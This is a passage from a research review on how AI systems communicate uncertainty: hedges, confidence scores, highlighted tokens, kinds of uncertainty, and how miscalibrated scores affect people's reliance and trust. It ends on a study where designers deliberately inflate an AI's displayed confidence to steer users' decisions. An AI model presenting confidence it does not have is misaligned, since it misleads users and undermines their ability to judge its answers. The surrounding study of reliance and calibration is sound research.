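|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
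| Final answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |

When the AI used first-person hedges, people agreed with it less, were less confident and were more accurate than when it gave plain answers. All three differences were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same directions, but these could be due to chance. People without the AI did best, as expected given that the AI was wrong half the time.

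There is little evidence that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones. Kim and colleagues compared the two hedged groups directly and found no significant difference in agreement, accuracy or confidence. For agreement, comparing hedged with unhedged answers within each group even suggests that impersonal hedges work better. They lowered agreement from 84.7% to 70.9%, while first-person hedges lowered it from 79.5% to 73.4%.

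The two kinds of hedge did differ in their effect on people's desire to use the system, which averaged 2.91 on a five-point scale with first-person hedges, 3.36 with impersonal ones and 3.25 with plain answers. When Kim and colleagues asked why the system sounded uncertain, 21% of the first-person group blamed the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. People in the impersonal group more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question.

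### Does hedging help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

A hedge could make people more sceptical of everything without making them any better at spotting mistakes. Suppose an AI is right on a share q of yes-or-no questions. If hedging lowers people's acceptance of right answers by d_R and of wrong answers by d_W, their accuracy changes by

$$(1-q)\,d_W - q\,d_R.$$

Kim and colleagues' first-person hedges lowered acceptance of right answers by 3.0 points, from 92.2% to 89.2%, and of wrong answers by 8.4 points, from 56.4% to 48.0%. With an AI that is right half the time, hedging every answer this way would therefore raise people's accuracy by about 3 points. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people reacted the same way, hedging would lower their accuracy by about 2 points. Impersonal hedges lowered acceptance by 11.7 points for right answers and 15.2 points for wrong ones,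 so with the more accurate AI they would lower people's accuracy by 9 points.

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was right. It could still help by prompting people to check. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Over-reliance fell because some people found the right answer themselves, which Steyvers and colleagues' participants had little chance to do.

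The hedges also seem to have made people warier of unhedged answers. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people in the first-person group got the question right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that saw only plain answers. This helps explain why accuracy was 9 points higher in the first-person group than in the plain group, but only 2 points higher on hedged than on unhedged answers within the first-person group. However, the split between the AI's right and wrong answers was exploratory and rests on only four questions of each kind.

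*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tests this more directly. The study used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and GPT-4.1 tries to pick it out from 24 similar ones. The person can't see which piece GPT-4.1 has placed. The researchers showed transcripts to 210 people in Britain, who decided whether to accept each move or step in. GPT-4.1 had picked the right piece only 36% of the time.

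With its original messages, people accepted 79.0% of right moves and 78.3% of wrong ones. GPT-4.1 often just repeated the instruction it had received, which gave them nothing to check. Other groups also saw a precise description of the piece it had placed, with or without hedges:

| Message | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 points |
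| With description | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 points |
| With description, and hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 points |
| With description, and hedges where GPT-4.1 was unsure | 60.1% | 50.2% | 9.9 points |

In the third row, the researchers used the answer key to put hedges on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. People then did about as well as another group who could see the board. But no real system has an answer key, so this result is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

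For the last row, the researchers asked GPT-4.1 how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge when its estimates were widely spread. Of these hedges, 69% fell on wrong moves, which is hardly better than chance, since 64% of all moves were wrong. People accepted only 49% of the right moves that carried a hedge, against 87% of the same moves without one. They became more sceptical but no better at telling right moves from wrong ones. The difference between the second and fourth rows could be due to chance, but there is no sign that these hedges helped.

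GPT-4.1's uncertainty was no better than chance on these particular moves, with an AUROC of 0.5. The models in Steyvers and colleagues' study had values around 0.75, so hedges based on their confidence would have been informative. People respond to a hedge whether or not it is informative, and how much they gain depends mainly on where it appears and whether they can check the answer.

Hedging a correct answer makes it less persuasive. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, people's ratings on a 100-point scale moved an average of 10.6 points towards the AI's position after a hedged response and 15.6 points after a plain one. Emphatic wording, such as "undoubtedly", moved them 13.2 points, so it was no more persuasive than plain wording. People seem to take an answer without a hedge as already confident.

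### Newer models, other languages and repeated use

It therefore matters how often models hedge without being told to. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes earlier research in which models favoured decisive answers and hedged little. Poelitz and colleagues found much the same with newer models. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 hedged less than 1% of the time when they replayed the puzzle instructions. GPT-5 asked for clarification on 16.7% of the instructions when it saw the pieces as images, and the other two asked less often.

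Steyvers and colleagues' method of reading a model's confidence is also harder to use now. Poelitz and colleagues could not get token probabilities for GPT-5 or GPT-5.5, so they had to ask the models how confident they were. Such self-reports vary in quality. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that current models still report more confidence, on average, than their accuracy justifies. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored models by the average squared gap between their stated confidence and the result, so lower is better. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, but the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time. These studies did not test readers, so they don't show whether today's answers mislead people as much as GPT-3.5's did.

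The same hedge can also mean different things in different languages. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 135 people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese. Participants saw hard geography questions with only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. Hedges had about the same effect in French and German as in English. The Japanese speakers were more willing to rely on the AI after a hedge in Japanese than after one in English.

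Japanese speakers hedge more in ordinary conversation, so a hedge may tell them less about the speaker's doubts. When prompted to express its certainty, GPT-4o also hedged more in Japanese, where 59% of its expressions were hedges, while in English nearly all were moderate or strong. The extra hedging did not necessarily make the Japanese version safer, because Japanese speakers relied on 79% of strongly worded replies, compared with 66% in English, and more of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong in Japanese.

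Rathi and colleagues multiply the two rates to estimate how often people would rely on a strongly worded answer that was wrong. Their estimates for GPT-4o are 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. These are projections, because the error rates come from a different set of questions and participants never saw the answers. A reader who saw an absurd answer might reject it, however confident it sounded.

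Less is known about the effects of using a hedging system for a long time. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when people learned whether an assistant had been right, a helpful one became more persuasive than an unhelpful one, though the study did not test hedges. At the end, both kinds of assistant argued for wrong answers, and people switched to those answers 29% of the time, although they had started out 95% confident on average. A good record can therefore make a later mistake more convincing. Everyday conversations also mix hedges with sources, explanations and other cues, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, while most experiments vary only one or two at a time.

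Kim and colleagues' participants answered eight questions in a single session and learned how they had done only at the end, if at all. Someone who used the same system for a month and checked its answers would find that half of its hedged answers and half of its unhedged ones were right, and would then have good reason to ignore the hedges.

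## How do scores, bars and highlighted words change expectations?

Hedges such as "I'm not sure" distinguish only a few levels of doubt, and readers have to guess how much doubt each one expresses. A percentage, a bar or a shaded word can show finer differences. How much users can learn from these displays depends on how the system produces them.

### How does a system produce a score?

Most scores come from token probabilities, the model's own estimate or agreement among repeated answers. Token probabilities are easy to use when the answer is a single letter. A longer answer has a probability for every token, and multiplying them gives longer answers lower scores. If every token has a probability of 95%, a 20-token answer scores 36% and a 60-token answer scores 5%. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities and converting the result back to a percentage gives 95% for both, but it can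 hide a mistake. If a model gives 5% to a date and 99% to each of the other 59 tokens, the answer still scores 94%.

Token probabilities also reflect both uncertainty about facts and choices of wording, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains. A model may always name Canberra as the capital of Australia but begin its answer with "Canberra" half the time and "The capital" the other half. The first word then has a low probability, although the fact is not in doubt.

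Asking a model how sure it is gives one number for the meaning of the whole answer, but the model generates that number as text too, and it is often too high. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that prompting alone does not consistently remove overconfidence. Developers can also train a model by penalising the squared gap between its stated confidence, c, and the outcome, scored as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.7(1 − c)² + 0.3c². This is lowest when c is 0.7, so exaggerating confidence increases the expected penalty.

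To measure agreement, the system answers the same question several times. A method called semantic entropy groups the answers that mean the same thing and calculates how widely they are spread:

$$H = -\sum_{C} p(C)\,\ln p(C),$$

where p(C) is the probability of group C. Suppose that seven answers out of ten date a bridge to 1932, two to 1930 and one to 1923. Using these shares as the probabilities, H is 0.80. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) describes converting entropy to a confidence that starts at 1 when H is zero and falls towards 0 as H grows. The function e^(−H) does this, and here it gives 45%. A display that simply reported the share of answers in the largest group would show 70%.

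Agreement between answers doesn't prove they are accurate, because none of these methods checks them against an outside source. A model that makes the same mistake ten times scores 100%. If it is asked to name a French river and gives ten different correct answers, it looks very unsure.

### One score, several scores or highlighted words?

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested three displays on the same AI answers. Their 192 participants were Americans who had used language models but did not work in medicine, and nearly all had a degree. Each participant answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with help from responses GPT-4o mini had written in advance. Four of the responses were right and four were wrong. Participants could follow the links in a response or search Google in a panel on the same page, and the researchers logged both.

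One group of 48 saw no uncertainty display. A second group saw a red bar showing the model's estimate of its uncertainty about the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that connected the main claim to the arguments for and against it, with a percentage for each. These percentages also came from the model's estimates, after some adjustment.

The fourth group saw the words shaded in red, darker where the model had given them a lower probability. If a word consisted of several tokens, the researchers averaged the tokens' log probabilities. Participants could point at a word to see its exact score, or adjust a threshold to hide the less uncertain ones.

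| | No display | Whole-answer bar | Step scores | Highlighted words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0%* |
| Matched when the AI was right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Matched when the AI was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Final answer correct | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09* | 3.96* | 4.16 |
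| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.58 | 3.50 | 3.44 | 3.62 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the group with no display, in the rows that average over all eight questions.

Highlighted words made people more likely to agree with the AI (odds ratio 1.62, after allowing for differences between people and questions). Agreement rose by about 6 percentage points for both right and wrong answers, so the highlights did not help people tell them apart. Because half the answers were wrong, the extra agreement hurt people's accuracy as much as it helped. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted the same way, their accuracy would have risen by nearly 5 points.

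Step scores did not change how often people agreed with the AI, but they reduced outside checking. With step scores, people clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without a display (odds ratio 0.42), and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2% (odds ratio 0.81). They also reported relying on the AI more often, on 74.3% of questions compared with 67.5% (odds ratio 1.87). The size of the drop in link clicks is doubtful because the paper also reports the step group's click rate as 11.8% for right answers and 20.4% for wrong ones, both too low to average 31.8%.

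Villavicencio and colleagues worry that people treated the step scores as a substitute for checking. But the step group searched more often when the AI was wrong (33.9% of questions) than when it was right (15.7%). The group with no display searched at an overall rate close to 33.9%, with no significant difference between right and wrong answers. Step scores may therefore have mostly reduced searching when the answer was right. People who saw them still accepted as many wrong answers as people with no display.

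The whole-answer bar lowered people's confidence in their own answers by 0.23 standard deviations, and step scores lowered it by 0.40. Some loss of confidence was probably justified, because people with no display rated their confidence at 4.25 out of 5 but got only about two-thirds of the questions right.

No display significantly changed accuracy. The researchers suggest that the model's scores were overconfident and that the questions were too hard for people to correct the AI even when they checked. One participant reported searching carefully and feeling very confident, but got half the questions wrong.

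The study can't show how much of this was due to the format, because the method of estimating uncertainty changed with it. The highlighted words used token probabilities, while the bar and the step scores used the model's own estimates. The researchers argue that each level of detail calls for a different method in practice, and they checked that the displays did not obviously contradict one another. The comparison is realistic, but highlighting words might have worked better with a better measure of uncertainty.

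### What does a highlight mean?

An earlier experiment kept the format the same and changed the measure. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers three short Python tasks with code already written by OpenAI's Codex model in 2022. All the code contained errors, and participants had ten minutes to fix each piece.

Each programmer did one task without highlights, one with the improbable tokens highlighted and one with the tokens most likely to need editing highlighted. To find the tokens most likely to need editing, the researchers had asked six other programmers to fix each piece of code, then highlighted every token that at least four of the six had changed. The two methods highlighted almost the same amount of text, 205 and 203 characters.

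| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Tokens likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 9.27 | 9.61 | 8.59 |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Same tokens left unchanged without highlights | – | 76.8% | 53.5% |

Programmers finished about 10% faster with highlights on likely edits than with highlights on improbable tokens. The advantage over having no highlights was only marginally significant, and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The time limit may have hidden a larger effect, because 44% of programmers ran out of time with highlights on likely edits, compared with 70% in each of the other two conditions.

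In one task, the code was supposed to convert a number to base 7, but it added an unwanted "0" to the end of every result. The edit-based method highlighted only that zero. The probability-based method highlighted words such as "class", "if", "else" and "return", all of which were correct. A token can be improbable because there are several good ways to continue the code. Programmers who read the highlight as a warning of an error will waste time on correct code. One participant found so many of these highlights that he ignored them.

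Highlights can also have nearly the opposite meaning. In research on explaining AI, they mark the parts of the input that mattered most to the model's prediction (Sun, 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*). *HoT* (2025) uses them to mark the facts that support an answer, and warns that they may lead users to accept wrong answers. It tested a possible remedy by having another model, Gemini 3 Flash, rate each highlight. Gemini gave low confidence to 13.8% of highlights in wrong answers and 6.0% in right ones. But it gave high confidence to 73.0% of the highlights in wrong answers, so many of them would still look reassuring.

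The edit-based highlights in the programming study were a best case, because they came from people who had fixed the same code. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that a commercial tool could learn to predict edits from records of what programmers change. But such a tool would not highlight the mistakes that programmers usually miss.

Highlights also cannot mark missing code. Deleting the extra zero in the base 7 task was enough to pass the tests, but the code still failed in one special case. Three of the nine people with edit-based highlights submitted this incomplete fix, as did three of the ten with probability-based highlights and two of the eleven with none. The highlights didn't clearly make the mistake more common, but the three people who made it with edit-based highlights submitted their code sooner than the others.

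Several programmers said they assumed that code without a highlight was correct. The same assumption could help explain the medical study's result, since shading the doubtful words may have made the rest of the answer look safe.

### Do displays help people decide what to check?

Highlights are more useful when they mark something people can easily look up. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked people to compare cars using a search tool built on GPT-3.5. For one car, the tool tended to give the cargo space with the seats up when people needed it with the seats down. In the first experiment, people often relied on such errors. In the second, colour-coded highlights on doubtful information substantially increased how often people spotted errors, and their choices became more accurate. A car's cargo space is much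 easier to check than the answer to a difficult medical question.

Some displays lower trust even when they indicate high confidence. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) tested how 4,927 American adults reacted to responses from Google's AI Overviews. Some participants saw low-confidence text in orange, and others also saw high-confidence text in green. Highlighting made people less willing to trust or share the responses, whether it marked high or low confidence. Perhaps any confidence marking reminds people that the answer could be wrong. Many of the questions were about policy debates, such as the effect of gun control on crime, so the results don't show whether the loss of trust was justified.

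*Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) found that participants rated all six ways of displaying a response's factual accuracy as more trustworthy than a version without scores. Trust in the response rose among people who had first thought it inaccurate and fell among those who had thought it accurate. Some of this change might have happened without the scores, because very high or low first ratings tend to be followed by more moderate ones.

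Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025) looked at mental models more directly in *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*. They gave 101 health professionals and advanced medical students diagnostic advice with no, moderate or high amounts of information about its uncertainty. Both moderate and high amounts made participants' mental models better calibrated, and this improvement statistically explained some of the information's effect on appropriate reliance. The experiment varied the information, not the mental models, so it gives weaker evidence that better mental models caused the better reliance.

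The wording of a score can also help. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) compared four formats and found that a calibrated frequency, such as "right 7 times out of 10", helped people adjust their reliance to the AI's uncertainty. But people still switched to wrong answers with all four formats.

With long answers, people also have to choose which of many doubtful passages to check. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to mark anything that seemed uncertain in long texts written by Qwen3-8B. Their doubts ranged from single words to whole passages, and some were about how sentences related to each other. One reader noticed that a text gave 1054 as the year something was observed but 1968 as the year it was first detected. Scores for individual words could easily miss that contradiction.

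The U-Lens system groups doubtful content into items to inspect, ranks them, explains the concern and suggests what to do. In a test with 18 people who could check only a limited amount, it made verification more efficient than a plain display of confidence cues did, and it helped people put their effort in the right places. This is promising, but the study was small and the system's designers ran it.

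### Noisy data and missing knowledge

A single score also hides the reason for the uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the data, while epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge. For example, two houses with the same recorded features may sell for different prices because one has a better view. More examples won't remove this variation, though recording the view might. But if the model has seen few houses of this type, more examples should help. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* notes that token probabilities alone cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

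In *Balancing the Unknown*, Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025) tested whether people treat "data uncertainty" and "knowledge uncertainty" differently. In their first experiment, 80 people each estimated the prices of 12 houses, saw a price range from a simulated AI and could then revise their estimates. Half learned that the range reflected data uncertainty, and half that it reflected knowledge uncertainty. All had to pass a test on what their term meant.

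People relied less on the AI as its uncertainty grew. For someone whose first estimate lay outside the AI's range, the fitted model implies that the weight of advice falls from about 0.84 at 10% data uncertainty to 0.61 at 80%. For knowledge uncertainty, it falls from 0.82 to 0.47 between the same levels. High knowledge uncertainty therefore appears to reduce reliance more than high data uncertainty, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

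The participants had no good reason to treat the labels differently. The researchers had moved the middle of each range away from the true price in proportion to the uncertainty, whichever label they used, so an 80% range was equally unreliable in both groups.

People changed their estimates less when their first guess already fell within the AI's range, and a wider range is more likely to include that guess. People can therefore take very uncertain advice as confirmation that they were right.

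In the second experiment, 80 other people made 16 estimates each. Everyone saw a range for the total uncertainty, and half also saw separate ratings for data and knowledge uncertainty, from "very low" to "very high". The average weight of advice was 0.45 with the separate ratings and 0.48 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People did not respond significantly differently to data and knowledge uncertainty at any level. In an exploratory analysis, people rejected advice more often when they could see that one kind of uncertainty was high. Holstein and colleagues did not test whether this improved their estimates.

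Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026), in *More Than Confidence Scores*, did find a difference between the two kinds of uncertainty. They asked 240 people to predict health insurance costs, and showing either kind reduced reliance compared with showing predictions alone. Data uncertainty had the stronger effect, the reverse of the trend in the first house-price experiment. In an earlier experiment with the same task and number of people, *Layers of Uncertainty* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2025) found that displaying low uncertainty increased trust. Together, these studies show that people respond to the amount of uncertainty, but not which kind matters more.

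The distinction may matter more when people decide what to do next. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) gave clinicians two scenarios about an AI that prescribes treatment, one for each kind of uncertainty, without naming the kinds. 59.8% said they would review the two cases in fundamentally different ways. When the data were ambiguous, 71.0% wanted a summary of the competing options, compared with 36.9% when the AI lacked knowledge. The share who wanted the AI to make no recommendation was 15.3% in the first case and 46.9% in the second. These are stated preferences, and clinicians might act differently with a real patient.

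Labelling uncertainty as either aleatoric or epistemic may also be too simple. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* argues that this division conflates several ideas. It distinguishes how uncertain a prediction is from how much new data should reduce that uncertainty. A developer deciding whether to collect more data needs to know the expected reduction, while a user deciding whether to accept an answer needs to know how uncertain it is now.

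## What happens when the displayed confidence is wrong?

Uncertainty displays can mislead users when the confidence scores are wrong. A system that is right 70% of the time is overconfident if its scores average 80% and underconfident if they average 60%. Users who don't notice may follow wrong answers when the scores are too high, or reject right ones when they are too low. If users do notice the error, they may lose trust in the answers as well as the scores.

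### Do people notice a ten-point error?

In an online experiment, 126 people decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People without help got about 65% of these photographs right. The experiment used the judge-advisor method, with a simulated AI that gave a confidence score with each answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its confidence scores averaged 60% for one group of 42, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

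After ten practice questions, participants said whether they thought the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 28.6% of the people with the underconfident AI and 26.2% of those with the overconfident AI chose correctly, slightly worse than random guessing among the three options. Nobody told participants which answers were right, so they could judge the AI only by how often it agreed with them.

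The wrong scores still made the AI's advice less helpful. Over the next 30 questions, advice from the calibrated AI raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, compared with 7.2 points for the overconfident AI and 6.5 for the underconfident one. People switched to more wrong answers when the AI was overconfident, and to fewer right answers when it was underconfident.

The researchers call these errors misuse and disuse, but their measures differ from over-reliance and under-reliance. Misuse is how often a person switches to a wrong answer from the AI, and the rate was 29.6% with the underconfident AI. Disuse is how often a person does not switch to a right answer from the AI, and the rate was 73.2% with the overconfident AI. The disuse rate appears to include questions the person had already answered correctly, which would make it higher than the share of right answers people rejected.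 If people started out right on 65% of the questions the AI got right, they rejected only about 8% of its right answers.

The researchers also used "calibrated" loosely. They matched the average score to the AI's accuracy but let individual scores vary by up to 15 points, so right answers did not have to score higher than wrong ones.

### Does it help to tell people about the error?

In a second experiment, with another 126 people, the researchers told each group before the practice questions whether its AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. After each practice question, participants also learned whether they had been right, and at the end they saw the AI's overall accuracy. About three quarters now described their AI's confidence correctly, but their decisions were no better.

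| | Underconfident AI | Calibrated AI | Overconfident AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average displayed confidence | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy gain, no warning | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |
| Accuracy gain, with warning | 7.0 points | 12.5 points | 8.0 points |
| Misuse, with warning | 32.1% | 29.1% | 31.6% |
| Disuse, with warning | 80.3% | 72.7% | 80.4% |

With the overconfident AI, the warning significantly reduced misuse, but disuse rose from 73.2% to 80.4%. By the same rough estimate as before, people rejected about 15% of the AI's right answers, up from about 8%, and lost about as much good advice as the bad advice they avoided.

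People had reason to distrust the scores, but they also came to trust the predictions less, even though the AI was equally accurate in all three groups. This is most surprising for the underconfident AI, because its users had just learned that it was right more often than its scores suggested, which should have made them more willing to follow it.

The warning may have made people too cautious about the overconfident AI. It gave the example of an AI that shows 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a 20-point gap that is twice the real one. Ten practice questions could not have corrected this impression, because an AI that is right 80% of the time would get seven or fewer out of ten about a third of the time.

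### What do confident mistakes do to trust?

Larger errors in displayed confidence are easier to spot. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) used a betting game with 60 questions. For each question, players saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence, decided whether the answer was right, and bet up to 10 cents on their decision. They found out immediately whether they had won. The questions were fictional, so players couldn't know the answers or look them up.

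In ordinary rounds, the AI had a 70% chance of being right. Its right answers had confidence scores between 45% and 85%, and its wrong ones between 20% and 55%. A player who accepted every answer with a score above 45% and rejected the rest would be right 91% of the time. The control group, which saw only ordinary rounds, was right 89% of the time.

The researchers describe these scores as calibrated, but every answer above 55% was right and every answer below 45% was wrong. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones very well, but their expected calibration error was nearly 0.3, which is poor. The control group did well because players could learn the pattern in the scores, even though the percentages were wrong.

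Another group saw ten ordinary questions, then five wrong answers with confidence scores between 70% and 100%, then 45 more ordinary questions. They bet an average of 5 cents and won 78% of their bets, while the control group bet an average of 7 cents and won 89%.

Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confidently wrong answers. In the table below, winnings are counted from question 19 onwards. The other two columns cover the questions after question 40, when players had seen at least 21 ordinary questions since the last planted mistake.

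| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet | Bets won | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 cents | 92% | 207 cents |
| 1 | 6.4 cents | 88% | 188 cents |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 82% | 193 cents |
| 5 | 5.3 cents | 90% | 158 cents |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 86% | 147 cents |
| 9 | 5.8 cents | 84% | 118 cents |

A single confident mistake did not significantly reduce players' bets. Five mistakes reduced bets by about 1.4 cents, and seven or nine reduced them no further. Winnings kept falling, though, because players who had seen more mistakes were also worse at judging the answers. Each group had only 27 to 39 people, which may be why players who saw three mistakes earned slightly more than those who saw one.

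Players could bet that an answer was right or wrong, so a small bet means that a player doubts her own reading of the confidence score. Dhuliawala and colleagues instead treat the size of a bet as a measure of trust in the AI. After five confident mistakes by the AI, players eventually regained most of their ability to use the scores, but not their confidence in that ability. They judged the answers almost as well as the control group, at 90% against 92%, but still bet 1.5 cents less.

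That caution was expensive. A bet of b cents with a probability p of winning earns, on average,

$$b\,p - b\,(1-p) = b\,(2p-1).$$

With the late averages, this comes to about 4.2 cents a question after five confident mistakes and 5.7 cents in the control group. If the first group had bet as much as the control group without judging any better, they would have earned 5.4 cents, so most of the difference came from betting too little. In this game, anyone who expects to be right more than half the time earns the most on average by betting the full 10 cents, so even the control group was too cautious. But players who had just seen five bad scores in a row could not know that the bad scores had ended.

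Distrust also spread to other types of question. When only one type, maths or trivia, had confidently wrong answers, players' bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type and by 0.53 cents on the other, even though each question was labelled with its type.

### Why did people miss one error and punish the other?

People barely noticed that the scores were wrong in the first city-photo experiment, but they reacted strongly in the betting game. The errors differed in size and in how easily people could discover them. The city-photo scores were ten points too high or too low on average, and people in the first experiment never learned which answers were right.

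Users would have had trouble seeing the ten-point error from feedback alone. If an AI shows 80% and is right 70% of the time, it makes one more mistake in every ten answers than its scores imply. It would take about 64 answers for that gap to reach twice the standard deviation due to chance, so even an ideal Bayesian reasoner would need many answers to detect it. In the betting game, by contrast, a wrong answer with a score of 90% was the first exception to a pattern, and players immediately lost money on it.

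How common errors are in everyday use affects which result is more relevant. A writer who asks a chatbot for historical dates and never checks them is like the city-photo participants. A programmer whose code crashes a minute after the system gave it a score of 95% is more like a participant in the betting game.

### Can people learn to correct the scores?

If the scores are wrong in a consistent way, people can learn to read them differently. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots and a simulated AI's judgment of which colour had the most dots, with a confidence score. Participants decided whether the AI was right and immediately learned the result. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could do well only by learning what the scores meant. The AI was right half the time.

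| Scores | The AI was usually right when the score was | Correct, first 10 trials | Correct, last 10 of 50 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | below 50% | 42% | 69% |

By the end of the experiment, people did as well with overconfident or underconfident scores as with standard ones. People using the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first, but only 19% in the last ten trials.

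Li and Steyvers model this learning with an equation that turns the displayed confidence, c, into the chance a person gives the answer of being right, v:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

Here b is a person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly that person responds to differences between scores. Participants initially averaged about 0.60 for b and 0.69 for w. Someone with those values would take a score of 70% to mean a 77% chance of being right. For the overconfident AI, the researchers' settings imply that only about a quarter of answers displayed at 70% were right, and about 95% of those displayed at 80%.

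After each trial, the person compares v with the result and adjusts b and w, much as in the delta rule. If an answer she believed turns out to be wrong, b falls, and she trusts every score a little less. If the score was above 50%, w falls too, so high scores become less persuasive.

Reversed scores are harder, because w has to become negative. Among people shown reversed scores, 44% were still right at most 60% of the time over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. On average, their w ended close to zero, which means they had learned to ignore the scores but not to read them backwards.

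This result is encouraging for imperfectly calibrated systems, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Someone who knew the pattern could have judged 97% of the answers correctly, and the AI made plenty of mistakes for users to learn from. Current models make far fewer mistakes, and their scores may separate right answers from wrong ones less clearly.

Players in the betting game had learned to use badly calibrated scores, but the five confident mistakes temporarily broke the pattern they had learned. A designer who worries only about average calibration could overlook this problem. The expected calibration error was almost the same in every group, because a few bad scores among 60 hardly affect an average.

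### Is too little confidence as harmful as too much?

Dhuliawala and colleagues also tested five right answers with confidence scores between 10% and 40%. These answers reduced players' bets much less than confidently wrong answers did, but they reduced winnings nearly as much. Players earned 4.2 cents a question afterwards, compared with 4.0 after the confidently wrong answers and 5.2 in the control group.

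Displaying too little confidence can be a worse error than displaying too much when users know less than the AI. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 hard logic puzzles with five possible answers each. In a pilot, people had solved about 26% of the puzzles alone. The simulated AI solved half of them and described its confidence as high, medium or low. Participants answered each puzzle before and after seeing the AI's advice.

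The AI's advice raised accuracy by 20 points on puzzles where it displayed high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one, but by only 2 points on puzzles where the confidence was reversed.

Fregosi and colleagues report the two kinds of mistake as odds, converted here to percentages. When people started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, they gave up their answer about 12% of the time if its confidence was low and 32% if it was high. When people started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, they kept their own about 86% of the time if its confidence was low and 35% if it was high.

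Low confidence on right answers changed more decisions than high confidence on wrong ones. It also had more opportunities to do harm, because participants solved only a quarter of the puzzles on their own and so seldom had a right answer that a confident mistake could make them abandon. Confident mistakes are a greater risk for experts who are usually right on their own. The comparison is imperfect because each combination of accuracy and confidence came with different puzzles, and all participants saw them in the same order.

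### Can exaggerated confidence improve decisions?

If people ignore too much good advice, a designer might try to help by making the AI look more certain than it is. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested this idea on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, detecting sarcasm and predicting incomes. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants and was roughly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.074.

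The researchers first collected thousands of decisions and trained a model to predict how people respond to advice. People changed their answers at all, even slightly, only about half the time. The researchers then used the model to choose an exaggeration that should make people's final answers as good as possible. If c is the original confidence in the recommended answer, the displayed confidence is

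$$c' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha\,\ell+\beta)}}, \qquad \ell=\log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

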